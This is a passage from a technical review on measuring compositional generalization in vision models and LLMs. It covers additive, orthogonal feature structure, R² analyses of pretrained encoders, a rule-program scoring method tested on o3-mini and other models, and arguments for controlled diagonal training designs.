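For factors with two values each and a standard training method, they prove that the features must then be additive, with one vector per value. The vectors must also be orthogonal across factors, which means that changing the colour moves the features at a right angle to changing the shape:

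(u_red − u_blue) · (u_square − u_circle) = 0

In this setting the converse holds too, so features with both properties are enough for generalization.

The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on stability. If four clouds of points are centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the first moves to (1.2, 1.1), the centres are no longer exactly additive. But a linear classifier that separates any three of the clouds with the widest possible margin still labels the fourth correctly. Only its probabilities change with the choice of training clouds. Accurate generalization therefore requires at most approximate additivity. Exact additivity follows only from the stricter demand of stability, that the probabilities be identical whichever clouds are used for training.

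Pretrained models partly have this structure. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, R², which measures additive structure, was 0.4 to 0.6 for the relevant features, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions of different factors was about 0.1 (0 means a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

The researchers then trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three image collections, models with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations. This is useful evidence, with some limits:

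- The R² covers only the directions that the linear classifiers use, so the two measurements overlap.
- The combinations were new to the classifiers but not necessarily to the pretrained models.
- Calculating R² takes pictures of all combinations, so it doesn't save the experimenter from having to produce the missing ones.

A compositional representation also doesn't guarantee a good score on every task. Lippl and Stachenfeld showed that a model with such a representation can still rely on a shortcut available in the training set. Measuring the representation helps to explain a score, but it can't replace testing the model on the task.

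### Asking for the rule

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose a test without held-out combinations, in which they show a large language model every combination and ask it for a program that generates the data. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a combination is new to such a model, and that correct outputs don't show what the model has understood.

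In one task, each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, so there are 16 strings. The output is a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and each letter determines four of the cells. An ideal program has one rule for each of the eight letters. A program that captures none of this structure can still be correct by listing all 16 strings with their grids.

Xu and colleagues score a program by the size L of its table of rules. Each rule counts one unit for every letter and every grid cell it mentions, and every wrong output adds 20 units. Eight rules with one letter and four cells each give L = 40, while the full list gives 16 · (4 + 16) = 320. The score is

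C = 100 · (320 − L) / 280,

limited to the range from 0 to 100.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, 57.1 when each controlled a two-by-two block, 27.3 when each controlled a column, and 0.7 when each controlled randomly chosen cells. The ideal program is equally short in all four cases, so its success depended on how easy the pattern was to spot in text written row by row. GPT-4o scored 0 in all four cases. Both models are old, and their scores should not be read as an upper limit for models from late 2026.

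The rule scores also differ from results on an ordinary test. Xu and colleagues showed the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 eight of the 16 examples and asked for outputs for new strings. It got 100% right for rows and 86.7% for blocks, but its rule scores were 64.5 for rows and 1.9 for blocks. Across the four models in this comparison, the two measures were not significantly correlated.

A model can apply a pattern without writing it as a compact program. It may also detect the pattern and still write out the list, since the list is a correct answer. The conversion from programs to tables of rules relies on hand-made heuristics, which will be hard to extend to complicated tasks.

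The advantage over held-out tests is also smaller than it seems. Xu and colleagues link letters to cells at random, so those links are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Their ordinary test with eight examples therefore has little leakage, and an experimenter could use random links just as well in a diagonal design.

### The case for controlled exposure

The strongest objection to diagonal tests is that they are artificial. Few people need a model that names the colour of a square on a plain background, and a small network trained on such pictures may learn very differently from a model trained on web data.

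In a diagonal design, the experimenter can list the training cells, but tests on natural data can't establish with the same certainty which combinations a model was trained on. Wiedemer and colleagues had to rely on captions and an image tagger to decide whether two objects had ever occurred together. If a caption leaves out the bench behind the dog, that co-occurrence isn't counted, even though the image shows both. Qu and Xie used words as a stand-in for objects, and Peng and colleagues used COCO as a stand-in for the training data.

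Control also lets experimenters test causes. In web data, common pairs usually consist of common objects, and they may appear in clearer pictures with better captions. Statistical corrections can remove some of these differences, but only those that someone has measured. On a grid, an experimenter can change one property of the training set, train again and compare. Sethi and colleagues did this with image generators and found that, with the total number of pictures fixed, using more distinct combinations helped more than using more pictures of each one.

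Exact control is possible without toy pictures. Kempf and colleagues used real photographs and drawings, and controlled only which objects appeared in which style. The main obstacle is that each change to the training set requires training another model, which is impractical for the largest models. For those models, an experimenter can make up new values, such as invented words or random links between letters and cells, and arrange them in a diagonal design within the fine-tuning data or the prompt.
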